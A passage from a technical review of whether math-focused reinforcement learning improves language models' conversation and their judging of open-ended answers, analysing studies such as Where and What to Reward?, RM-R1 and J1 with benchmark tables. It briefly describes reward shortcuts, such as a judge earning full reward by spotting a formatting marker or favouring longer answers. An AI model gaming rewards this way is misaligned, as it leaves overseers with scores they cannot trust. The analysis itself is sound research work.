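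These models gave their own verdicts instead of comparing responses, and their agreement with one another doesn't show that they agree with people. Average thinking length also varied widely, from 33 tokens per question for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Since 33 tokens is barely enough for a couple of sentences, the two modes may hardly have differed for Claude.

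## Models trained on math and tested in conversation

Experiments that train the same model in several ways can show what the training did, which switching a model's thinking on and off can't. Most of these experiments test how well the model answers open-ended prompts, not how well it judges other models' answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about judging. But if math training doesn't help a model write better answers to such prompts, there is less reason to expect it to help the model recognise them.

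### One base model, different prompts and rewards

Comparisons of math training with preference training usually change both the prompts a model practises on and the reward for its responses. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the two. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model trained to continue text but not yet trained as an assistant. Every run used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts.

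The math prompts are competition problems. The web prompts are questions with known answers, mostly from science and engineering, with some from business, economics and history. The chat prompts are ordinary requests without an answer key, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project. The reward for math and web prompts can come from a verifier that checks the final answer, as in RLVR. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model that isn't given an answer key, can supply the reward for all three kinds of prompt.

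The table shows scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of open-ended answers that DeepSeek also used to evaluate R1. Versions of GPT-4 wrote the reference answers, and Qwen2-72B-Instruct was the judge.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
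| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half math, half chat | Verifier for math, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half math, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on math prompts with a verifier and training on chat prompts with a reward model lead to almost the same score in math, 79.8% and 79.2%. Math training also improves conversation, but only 45% as much as chat training does on AlpacaEval and 71% as much on Arena-Hard, whose prompts are more technical. When Yin and colleagues repeated the two runs on the 8B version of the model, the shares were similar, at 43% and 59%.

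### Learning to answer at all

The rise from 4.3 to 29.9 on AlpacaEval is weaker evidence than it looks for the broad view, on which reasoning training builds a general skill, because the base model was so poor at conversation. About a quarter of its Arena-Hard responses (25.6%) ran on until they hit the limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 3.2% after math training. A model that learns to give an answer and then stop will win many more comparisons, even if the content of its answers is no better.

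The timing of the gain also suggests this. After one pass through the math problems, the model's MATH500 score had risen by 4 points, but its AlpacaEval score was only 3.0. By the fifth pass, its AlpacaEval score had reached 27.2, and its score on HumanEval, a coding test, had risen from 7.3 to 81.1. The remaining ten passes added only 2.7 points on AlpacaEval. Yin and colleagues attribute the very low early scores mostly to the model still learning the format of a response. The chat run had also learned the format by the fifth pass, but its AlpacaEval score kept rising after that, from 42.4 to 61.2.

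Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is a useful comparison because Meta had already trained it to follow instructions. Math training with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2, while chat training with the reward model raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. This model also improved less at math from the math training (43.6% to 46.8% on MATH500), so there was less to transfer. Still, once a model can already converse, math training seems to improve its conversation only a little.

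The base model's gain also calls for caution because training on chat improved it on MATH500 almost as much as training on math did, though only 4.4% of the chat prompts concern math or statistics. The chat run's improvement was real, since reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of the problems to 20.0%. Almost any sensible reward apparently brings out abilities that a base model already has, so the model can improve at conversation after math training without learning anything from math that applies to conversation.

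### Is it the prompts or the reward?

Replacing the verifier with a reward model does little to fix the problem on math prompts, so the verifier is only part of the cause. The change adds 4.4 points on AlpacaEval and 1.6 on Arena-Hard with math prompts, compared with 12.7 and 7.8 with web prompts. This is probably because two solutions to a competition problem differ little in ways a reader would care about, apart from the final answer, so training with a reward model can improve little else. Answers to an economics question can differ more in clarity and helpfulness.

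When the reward model is held fixed, AlpacaEval scores rise steadily as the training prompts become more open-ended, from 34.3 for math to 61.2 for chat. Training on more verifiable data did not produce the same gain. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained on 230,000 web prompts with a verifier, scores 30.3, about the same as the math run with 5,000 prompts. A run with only 1,000 chat prompts and the reward model scores 34.8.

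The two mixed runs use the same prompts and differ only in how they reward the math half. Rewarding that half with the verifier raises MATH500 by 2.4 points and lowers AlpacaEval by 7.5, while Arena-Hard stays the same. So even when half the training is conversation, rewarding the math half purely for correctness may make the model's open-ended responses worse.

Yin and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to distinguishing the broad view from the claim that a model improves at whatever its developers reward. They gave the same chat training to the base model and to a model that had already done the math run. The model with math training finished at 48.8 on AlpacaEval and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 61.2 and 79.4 for the model without it. Despite having more training in total, the math-trained model did much worse on AlpacaEval and about the same on Arena-Hard.

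The size of that drop is uncertain. The chat run's AlpacaEval score rose by 16 points in its last five passes, and repeating the run with two smaller reward models gave scores of about 54. Yin and colleagues also trained most of their models only once. There is no sign here that math training helps later chat training, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that it does harm.

### What a second judge changes

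A language model assigned all these conversation scores, and it might favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model. So Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the runs again.

| Run | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2 | AlpacaEval 2, Gemini | Arena-Hard, Qwen2 | Arena-Hard, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, verifier | 29.9 | 8.9 | 64.2 | 32.8 |
| Web, verifier | 35.1 | 11.4 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
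| Chat, reward model | 61.2 | 21.9 | 79.4 | 40.5 |

Gemini gave every run much lower scores but still ranked the chat run first. The chat run's lead over the math run shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard, still well outside the margin of error of about 2 points. The chat run writes longer answers, but it still leads the math run on Arena-Hard by 77.0 to 62.8 after a statistical correction for length and formatting.

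The order of the runs therefore seems reliable, but the size of the gaps between them seems much less so. Gemini didn't judge the base model, so only one judge assessed how much math training improved on it. No people took part in the comparison, and two language models can share a preference that users don't.

### Other models trained on math

As a separate check, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, compared models trained from an older base model, Qwen2.5-7B. They tested them on AlpacaEval, on a creative writing benchmark, and on WildBench, which uses real users' requests and scores answers from −100 to 100.

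| Model | Training | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base model | −65.8 | 4.5 | 39.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Reinforcement learning on math | 4.9 | 35.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Alibaba's general training as an assistant | 22.2 | 37.1 | 49.8 |
| Chat-trained, no thinking | Reinforcement learning on chat with a reward model | 13.4 | 48.4 | 50.7 |
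| Chat-trained, thinking | The same, with reasoning before each answer | 22.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | Instruct model fine-tuned on reasoning | 15.8 | 47.7 | 68.4 |

The jump from 4.5 to 35.4 on AlpacaEval closely resembles the one Yin and colleagues found, and so does the remaining gap to the chat-trained models. In creative writing, however, the math-trained model does about as well as the chat-trained ones, although higher scores are possible (Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 90.3). The similar scores may again come from learning to produce a proper answer, which all of these models did.

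Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that reasoning learned on math doesn't carry over well to open-ended tasks. But reasoning does seem to help in conversation when the reward depends on the quality of the conversation. They trained two models on chat with the same reward model and prompts, and the one that reasoned before answering did better on all three benchmarks.

### The Transferability Index

A larger survey reaches a more favourable verdict on reinforcement learning with math, though it measures something else. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models on four math benchmarks, four benchmarks of other reasoning, such as coding and medical questions, and four "non-reasoning" benchmarks. To compare the models, they defined a Transferability Index. For each group g of benchmarks, they take the average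 relative gain over the model's own starting point:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|} \sum_{b \in B_g} \frac{R_b^{\text{model}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}$$

Here B is the set of benchmarks in the group and R is a score. The index for non-reasoning tasks divides their gain by the gain in math:

$$TI_{\text{non}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{non}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

An index of 50 means that a model's relative gain on non-reasoning tasks was half its relative gain on math. A negative index means that the model improved on math but got worse on non-reasoning tasks.

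All nine fine-tuned models in the main comparison have a negative non-reasoning index, from −3.1 to −166.3. Five of the six models trained with reinforcement learning have a positive index, and the sixth scores −6.8. But most of the fine-tuned models started from instruction-tuned models, which already had conversational skills they could lose, while all the models trained with reinforcement learning started from base models, which had yet to learn those skills.

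Huan and colleagues removed this difference in a controlled experiment. They trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 math problems. One version learned to copy the worked solutions in which a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, reached the right answer. The other used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Base | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
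|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, average of four | Competition problems | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage, asked in a dialogue | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following explicit constraints | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Telling facts from fabrications | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning gave similar results in math but opposite results outside it. The index was −41.2 after fine-tuning and +29.3 after reinforcement learning.

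Most of that positive result comes from one benchmark, CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 182%. The gains on the other three were 9%, 1% and 14%, and without CoQA the index falls from 29.3 to about 5. The model is given the passage that CoQA's questions are about, so its initial score of 10% probably reflects the form of its answers as much as its understanding. The gain may therefore be another case of learning how to respond.

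Very negative values can also be misleading. A second fine-tuned version, trained to copy solutions written without long reasoning, has an index of −250.2. It lost less on the non-reasoning tasks than the first version did (45% against 65%), but its math gain was so small that dividing by it produces a huge negative number.

For open-ended responses, the main limitation is that all four non-reasoning benchmarks have checkable answers, and none measures whether people would like a reply. OpenThinker2-7B shows how much this can matter. Huan and colleagues give it an index of −34.6, a clear loss compared with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it was fine-tuned from. Bhaskar and colleagues found that it beats the same starting model by 10.6 points on AlpacaEval and 18.6 on creative writing, but loses by 6.4 on WildBench. Its developers fine-tuned it on the output of other reasoning models, so it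 may have learned some of their conversational habits along with their math.

Huan and colleagues also examined how much each kind of training changed the model's choice of words. They asked for a resignation email and checked which words the original model would have ranked differently. There were 14 such words for the model trained with reinforcement learning and 158 for the fine-tuned model, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a proof but out of place in this email. After reinforcement learning on math, the model still writes such an email much as it did before, which helps explain why this training does little damage to conversation and suggests why it also does little good.

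### From answering to judging

These results are what one would expect from the reward. A verifier gives the same reward to a rude solution and a kind one if both have the right answer, so this training doesn't teach a judge which tone people prefer or what they find tactful.

The argument has a gap, however, because a model may recognise quality that it can't produce. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three forms of this: recognising a fact one couldn't recall, checking a solution one couldn't find, and appreciating Shakespeare without being able to write like him. Its experiments cover only facts. Models taught invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, could confirm a fact before they could state it. In *UQ* (2025), OpenAI's successive reasoning models improved faster at checking answers to hard questions than at answering them. If the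 same held for advice or fiction, AlpacaEval scores would understate how much math training improves a model's judgment. But the *UQ* questions have right answers, and the pattern may not extend to matters of taste.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, tested whether models that give better answers are also better judges. They ranked 15 models twice, by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers and by how often they agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on other models' answers. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.97 on Arena-Hard and 0.84 on AlpacaEval.

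These correlations are strong, but they don't show that improving one skill improves the other. Larger and newer models tend to be better at both, and a model that resembles GPT-4o would also do well in both rankings. The figures also exclude every pair on which GPT-4o's choice changed when the order of the answers changed, which was more than half of them. Taste should matter most in these close calls. When they are included, the correlations fall to 0.79 and 0.74.

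The link looks much weaker within a single model. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, asked whether a judge that can answer a particular question is also better at judging another model's answer to it. A simple correlation would mislead here, because judges call most answers correct and so look accurate whenever the answer happens to be right. Lin and colleagues corrected for this with a partial correlation:

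$$r_{GJ|A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\, r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{GA}^2)(1 - r_{JA}^2)}}$$

G is whether the judge answers the question correctly, J is whether its verdict is right, and A is whether the answer it is judging is correct. The paper reports the result for 11 judges on three sets of questions: school math, exam questions and writing prompts. It was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 cases and never reached 0.5. On the writing prompts it ranged from 0.12 to 0.46. The method needs a correct answer to each item, so for writing prompts the judge presumably had to pick the response that people preferred, not write one. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether good writers are good judges of writing.

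When Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own answer to use as a reference, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average. On the exam questions, this also made judges more accurate if they could answer more than half of the questions themselves. Math training could plausibly improve judging in this way, with the judge solving the problem and comparing its answer with the response. This method doesn't work as well for advice, where a good reply may be very different from the one the judge would have written.

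A model can also be worse than another at open-ended tasks but better at judging responses to them. DeepSeek's distilled 8B Llama scores 23.8 on AlpacaEval in Bhaskar and colleagues' tests, well below the 32.1 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although it was 3 points better than that model at predicting human votes. Yin and colleagues trained models that differ only in prompts and reward, which would make a much cleaner test, but they didn't use those models as judges.

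*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) provides more direct evidence by testing models' verdicts on subjective criteria. Making leading proprietary models reason explicitly, or think harder, lowered their scores on most of the tasks. Among open models, Mistral-7B always benefited from reasoning, while Qwen2.5 had mixed results. Reinforcement learning on such verdicts also tended to shorten the models' reasoning, whereas successful training on math lengthens it as accuracy rises. The shortening would be expected if the extra reasoning added little reward, but the paper treats it as a flaw in the training and changes the reward to keep the reasoning long.

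## RM-R1: the same preference training from two starting points

Yin and colleagues gave the same chat training to a base model and to a math-trained copy of it, but tested only the answers the two models wrote. RM-R1 allows a similar comparison for judging. Chen and colleagues trained six judges on preference pairs, two at each of three sizes (7B, 14B and 32B). At each size, one judge (the "instruct" judge) started as Qwen2.5-Instruct, Alibaba's ordinary chat model, and the other (the "distilled" judge) started as a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. If long reasoning on math and code builds general judging skill, the distilled judges should judge chat as well as math better than the instruct judges do.

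### How a judge reaches its verdict

The instruct judges follow a detailed set of instructions called Chain-of-Rubrics:

1. The judge sorts the prompt as "reasoning" or "chat". Reasoning covers math, code and anything that takes specialist knowledge or several steps of inference. Chat covers conversation, rewriting for style, safety questions and general requests for help.
2. If the prompt is chat, the judge writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria for this particular prompt. It gives each criterion a weight and explains its choices. If the prompt is reasoning, the judge solves the problem itself.
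3. It compares the two responses, quoting or summarising them, and names the better one.

A rubric for the woman who wants to refuse her brother a loan might give 50% of the weight to whether the reply helps her say no, 30% to tact and 20% to clarity. The judge would solve the equation √(x + 6) = x itself, get x = 3, and reject the solution that also keeps −2. In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues describe the judge's own solution as the rubric for such problems.

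The sorting roughly separates verifiable tasks from open-ended ones, but factual conversation counts as chat even though a judge could check the facts.

The distilled judges got a much shorter prompt, with instructions to compare the responses impartially and name the better one. It didn't mention sorting, rubrics or solving the problem first.

### Copying judgments, then practising

The instruct judges began with distillation on about 8,700 written judgments, which covered 12% of the training pairs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts. About a quarter of its verdicts disagreed with the label, mostly on the harder chat pairs. In these cases Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the prompt, Claude's failed judgment and the correct label, and had it write a judgment that ended in the labelled verdict.

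Claude may have failed on these chat pairs because they are hard or because some of the labels are questionable. Either way, o3 had to argue for the label, so the judges learned to give plausible-sounding reasons for whichever response the dataset preferred. They probably also picked up some of Claude's and o3's values. Claude was used first partly because it paid more attention to safety, while o3 did better on harder prompts but tended to put helpfulness ahead of safety.

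The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO on the remaining pairs, about 64,000. The judge wrote seven judgments of each pair and received +1 for each judgment that picked the labelled response and −1 otherwise. The reward did not depend on the sorting, the rubric or the solution. The distilled judges skipped the first stage and went through reinforcement learning on all the pairs.

Chen and colleagues offer a formal argument for why copying judgments isn't enough. Suppose a judge can follow either a robust rule that always picks the labelled response or a shortcut, such as preferring the longer one. The rule and the shortcut disagree on a share ε of the judgments it copies and a share δ of all the cases it could meet. A judge that copies is penalised for the shortcut only on the share ε, while one that practises loses reward on the share δ. If developers keep a share α of all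 judgments, namely the successful ones, and the rule and the shortcut disagree on a share d of the discarded ones, then

$$\delta - \varepsilon = (1 - \alpha)(d - \varepsilon)$$

When 75% of judgments are kept, and the disagreement rate is 4% among those and 20% among the rest, δ is 8%. Reinforcement learning then penalises the shortcut twice as heavily as copying does.

RM-R1's own data don't fit this argument very well, because o3 rewrote the examples Claude failed on and they stayed in the training set. The bigger problem for open-ended prompts is that the proof defines the correct label as whatever the robust rule picks. That is reasonable for math, but chat labels may themselves reflect a preference for longer responses, in which case more training would strengthen the shortcut.

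### How a different rubric changes the verdict

One of the paper's examples is a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Response A is a bare list of eleven symptoms. Response B explains the disease, describes seven symptoms and recommends seeing a doctor.

A judge trained with reinforcement learning but without the distillation stage weighted relevance at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30% and clarity at 30%. It rated A's tidy list favorably, judged that B's explanation might be unnecessary, and chose A. The full RM-R1 judge weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. It judged two of the symptoms in A, painful red or yellow skin lesions and vision loss, to be atypical of the disease, and chose B.

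Chen and colleagues present the second rubric as the better one, and it does seem better. But a factual accuracy criterion changed the verdict, so the example mainly shows a rubric helping with the checkable part of a chat prompt.

The judge also checked the responses badly. Sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, and vision problems appear on standard lists of its symptoms. Response A includes jaundice and swelling of the hands and feet, both common signs that Response B leaves out. So RM-R1 reached the verdict that the paper treats as correct, but partly for a wrong reason, and nothing in its training could discourage this.

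Another example in the slides is closer to the woman's request for advice. Its rubric begins with empathy and emotional validation, and the judge rates the response that acknowledges the user's feelings higher. The priority on empathy has to come from the judge's earlier training, the judgments it copied or the labels, because whether empathy should come first can't be looked up.

### What the training pairs contain

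Chen and colleagues describe RM-R1 as a generalist judge, but most of its training pairs aren't chat. The types in the table are Chen and colleagues' own.

| Dataset | Pairs | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | 29,682 | Reasoning |
| Math-DPO-10K | 10,000 | Reasoning |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 8,000 | Reasoning |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | Chat (length bias) |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | Chat |
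| Magpie Pro | 2,030 | Chat |
| WildGuard | 6,709 | Safety |

Of the 72,146 pairs, 47,682 (66%) cover reasoning, 17,755 (25%) cover chat and 6,709 (9%) cover safety. Almost half of the chat pairs come from OffsetBias, a dataset meant to correct known biases in judges, such as a preference for long responses. The other 9,251 chat pairs, 13% of the total, cover chat in general.

The instruct judges therefore also got plenty of training in judging math and code. If anything, this should have helped them catch up with the distilled judges on those subjects.

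The data originally included even more math and code pairs. About 30% of the Skywork collection, which supplied most of the data, came from a subset called Magpie Ultra. In that subset, every rejected response contained a formatting marker that opens a turn in a conversation, and no accepted response did. A judge could have earned the full reward on these pairs by looking only for the marker. Chen and colleagues noticed this and removed the subset. Subtler patterns in the labels, such as a consistent preference for a certain tone, would be much harder to spot.

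### Better at math, no better at chat

The table shows the judges' accuracy on RM-Bench. In each cell, the instruct judge's score comes first and the distilled judge's second.

| Size | Chat | Safety | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 66.6 → 64.0 | 92.6 → 85.3 | 67.0 → 83.9 | 54.6 → 56.2 |
| 14B | 75.6 → 71.8 | 93.6 → 94.1 | 75.4 → 90.5 | 60.6 → 69.5 |
| 32B | 75.3 → 74.2 | 93.9 → 95.4 | 80.2 → 91.8 | 66.8 → 74.1 |

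Starting from a reasoning model raises the math score by 16.9 points at the smallest size, 15.1 at the middle size and 11.6 at the largest. It lowers the chat score by 2.6, 3.8 and 1.1 points, in the same order. The safety score falls by 7.3 points at the smallest size but rises by 0.5 at the middle size and 1.5 at the largest.

The math gains are far too large to be due to chance. They also suggest that a judge's original training still matters after preference training, at least for problems with a right answer. Both groups were trained on tens of thousands of reasoning pairs, and the instruct judges still didn't catch up.

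The chat losses are much less certain. The chat split has only 129 prompts, each with nine comparisons, because Liu and colleagues wrote the correct and the incorrect response in three styles each. A gap of about 3.5 points would be significant if those nine comparisons were independent, but it would have to exceed 10 points if a model always got all nine right or all nine wrong. The actual threshold is somewhere in between, so even the 14B loss of 3.8 points is probably not significant, though there is no sign of a gain either.

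The chat split is also a poor test of taste, because it tests whether judges can spot planted factual errors. Even spotting those errors seems to require little of what makes a judge good at math. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, an older chat model, has the highest chat score in the paper's RM-Bench results, 78.6%, but scores 52.3% on math, barely above chance.

The distilled judges are better at ignoring style. RM-Bench separates "easy" comparisons, where the correct response is longer or better formatted, from "hard" comparisons, where the incorrect response is longer or better formatted. The 7B instruct judge scores 79.2% on the easy ones and 59.7% on the hard ones, a gap of 19.5 points, while the 7B distilled judge has a gap of 7.8 points. The distilled judge also has the smaller gap at 14B (11.8 points versus 13.8) and at 32B (12.8 versus 15.9). A judge that can work out the answer can rely less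 on appearances. But these figures combine all four splits, so the improvement may come mostly from math.

RewardBench and RMB give a similar picture. The RMB figure is an overall score between 0 and 1, and the other columns are percentages.

| Size | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 94.1 → 88.9 | 74.6 → 66.2 | 85.2 → 78.4 | 86.7 → 87.0 | 0.664 → 0.551 |
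| 14B | 93.6 → 91.3 | 80.5 → 79.4 | 86.9 → 89.3 | 92.0 → 95.5 | 0.692 → 0.685 |
| 32B | 95.3 → 95.3 | 83.1 → 80.3 | 91.9 → 91.1 | 95.2 → 96.8 | 0.730 → 0.698 |

RMB matters most here because its prompts are the most open-ended of the three benchmarks, although its labels come from GPT-4. The distilled judge scores lower at every size, but the difference is tiny at 14B. The difference is larger at 32B, but about 80% of it comes from the harmlessness half of the benchmark. On pairs that test helpfulness, the two 32B judges score 79.1% and 78.2%.

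### RM-R1 against judges that don't reason at length

Some simpler judges also score higher on helpfulness than both 32B RM-R1 judges. Eurus-RM-7B, the small scalar model designed for hard reasoning tasks, gets 81.8% of the helpfulness pairs right, the most of any scalar model in the paper. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gets 81.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 83.8%, though both are chat models with no special training as judges.

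The order reverses on harmlessness pairs, where the 32B instruct judge scores 80.9% and Eurus scores 69.3%. This is why RM-R1's overall score of 0.730 is close to GPT-4o's 0.738, the best in the table. GPT-4o may have an advantage because a closely related model wrote the labels.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar model from the developers of the Skywork pairs, trails the 32B instruct judge on RM-Bench by 25.5 points in math (54.7% against 80.2%) but only 5.8 points in chat (69.5% against 75.3%). It leads by 8.3 points on RewardBench's Chat Hard, though Chen and colleagues warn that its training data may overlap with that test. The reasoning judge's advantage is again concentrated in math, although the two models differ in much more than reasoning.

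### What else differs between the two groups

The starting points differ in several ways besides reasoning training, and the largest of these differences is at 7B. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek built its distilled 7B model on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised in math. It built the 14B and 32B versions on the general Qwen2.5 base models. So the 7B comparison is between a general chat model and a math specialist, which may well explain why the distilled judge does so much worse there on Chat Hard, safety and RMB. Most of these losses shrink or disappear at 14B. The 7B results therefore provide little evidence of how learning to reason affects a judge.

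The instruct models had also learned something about both math and human preferences before they were trained as judges. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes fine-tuning on millions of examples, including math, code and logic, followed by two rounds of reinforcement learning. One round targeted reasoning, factuality and instruction following. The other used a reward model that scored responses on qualities such as truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness and harmlessness. DeepSeek's distilled models had only been trained to imitate R1's output, without any reinforcement learning of their own. This difference could help explain why the 32B instruct judge does better on harmlessness.

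Only the instruct judges had extra distillation from Claude and o3, and only their prompts included instructions to write rubrics. These differences would tend to favour them on chat, where the choice of criteria matters most. Their prompts also instructed them to solve each math problem first, which may have helped on math too.

The paper also doesn't report how well the distilled models judged before their preference training, so its results can't show how much that training helped. For code, at least, the independent tests in CodeJudgeBench suggest that it didn't improve their judging and may have made it worse.

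### What reinforcement learning does without copied rubrics

Chen and colleagues added the extra distillation because they believe that reinforcement learning alone often fails to discover good rubrics for chat, especially in smaller models. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen judgments that the model happens to write. If all seven judgments of the sickle-cell pair use relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity as criteria, rewarding any of them won't teach the judge to assess accuracy. A poor rubric will also lead to the right verdict about half the time, and the reward then reinforces that rubric.

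To test their recipe, they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with and without the additional steps and compared the results on RewardBench.

| 32B judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 |
| Full recipe | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 |

Reinforcement learning alone achieves most of the full recipe's gain on Reasoning (8.1 of 8.9 points) and Chat Hard (7.2 of 8.8), and more than half of it on Safety. But it makes the judge worse on ordinary chat, where the judge's errors rise from 15 to about 27 of the 358 pairs. With the full recipe, the judge gets 17 wrong, still slightly more than before training.

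One would expect this pattern if the model could learn to judge math through reinforcement learning alone but needed help with chat, but the evidence is weak. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the full recipe gets about 10 more pairs right on Chat, 7 on Chat Hard and 16 on Safety. None of these differences is significant if the scores are treated as independent. The experiment also covers only the 32B model, while the claim is mostly about smaller ones.

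An earlier version of the paper supports the claim more strongly. In that version, the judge trained with reinforcement learning alone had to write a rubric for every prompt, including math. It scored 93.8% on Chat, 78.1% on Chat Hard, 90.3% on Safety and 90.6% on Reasoning. Adding instructions to sort the prompts, and to solve the reasoning problems instead of writing rubrics for them, raised Reasoning to 95.8%, but Chat Hard stayed at 78.1% and Safety fell to 88.9%. Chat Hard rose to 83.1% and Safety to 91.9% only after distillation, which trained the judge to copy the judgments of stronger models.

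The effect of reinforcement learning alone on Chat Hard differs by 3.4 points between the two versions. This may be because the judge trained that way didn't have to write rubrics in the later version, or results may vary that much from one training run to another. Either is a reason not to read much into differences of two or three points elsewhere in the paper.

If distillation is what improves chat judgments, the judge may have learned which criteria Claude and o3 tend to use, rather than become better at reasoning about people's preferences. That would still be useful, but it would fit the broad view less well than it fits the claim that a judge learns whatever standards its developers train it on.

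Chen and colleagues also found that larger models gained more from the full recipe, and that the distilled 14B judge improved as they raised its limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens per judgment. Both results are averages over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. Much of RewardBench and RM-Bench is math and code, so longer reasoning might have raised the average without improving judgments of chat.

### A closer match at 32B

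The run with reinforcement learning alone allows a fairer comparison of the two starting points. Neither that judge nor the distilled judge had judgments to copy or instructions to sort prompts or write rubrics. At 32B, both also come from the same general base model.

| Starting point, 32B | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 |
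| Distilled reasoning model | 95.3 | 80.3 | 91.1 | 96.8 |
| Difference | +2.8 | −1.2 | +1.4 | +2.4 |

Only the difference on Reasoning is statistically significant. In the earlier version's figures, where the instruct judge did have to write rubrics, the distilled model leads on all four splits, by 1.5, 2.2, 0.8 and 6.2 points. Again, only the lead on Reasoning is significant.

So the distilled 32B judge probably scored slightly lower on Chat Hard in the main results more because the instruct judge had learned to copy judgments from Claude and o3 than because reasoning training did any harm. The comparison still isn't perfectly matched, because the instruct model also had Alibaba's preference training, and the judge trained with reinforcement learning alone received as much reward for correct formatting as for a correct verdict. The comparison also doesn't show a clear benefit for chat. Scores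 on RewardBench's Chat split are already too high to leave much room for improvement. RMB would be a better test, but the paper reports this experiment only for RewardBench.

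## J1: a judge trained on synthetic pairs from chat and math

Only a quarter of RM-R1's preference pairs covered chat, so its judges may have been trained on too little conversation to judge it well. For J1, the share was about three quarters. Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta trained it on about 22,000 pairs. About 17,000 have prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and 5,000 have prompts from MATH, a set of competition problems.

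J1's developers arranged for one response in each pair to be worse, so they knew which was better without anyone voting on or rating the pairs. How they made those responses worse largely determines what J1 could learn.

### Making a response worse on purpose

Saha, Li and colleagues had already used this method to train EvalPlanner, J1's predecessor, in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). For a math prompt, they had a language model write several solutions. They used one that reached the correct answer as the preferred response and one that didn't as the rejected response.

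WildChat prompts usually have no correct answer, so the method creates a rejected response by changing the prompt. A language model writes a modified instruction that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original, then writes a good answer to the modified instruction. This answer becomes the rejected response to the original prompt.

Suppose the woman from the earlier example asks how to refuse her brother a loan. The modified instruction might be to explain how to ask a brother for a loan. The rejected reply, written for that instruction, could be warm, well organised and full of sensible advice, but it wouldn't help her. A judge can learn to reject it by checking whether it answers her question. The method would never pair the reply that suggests what to say on the phone with the one that asks what she fears, because both answer her question.

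Whitehouse and colleagues fairly describe the WildChat prompts as typically subjective and non-verifiable, but the difference between the two responses is nearly as easy to check as a wrong answer in math. This makes the labels simple to produce and probably more reliable than votes. But they contain almost no information about which of two relevant answers people would prefer.

### Rewards for correct and consistent verdicts

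J1 learns through GRPO, with a reward of 1 when it picks the preferred response and 0 otherwise. The judge sees each pair in both orders within the same training batch. This discourages it from choosing by position, since a judge that always picks the first response is right only half the time.

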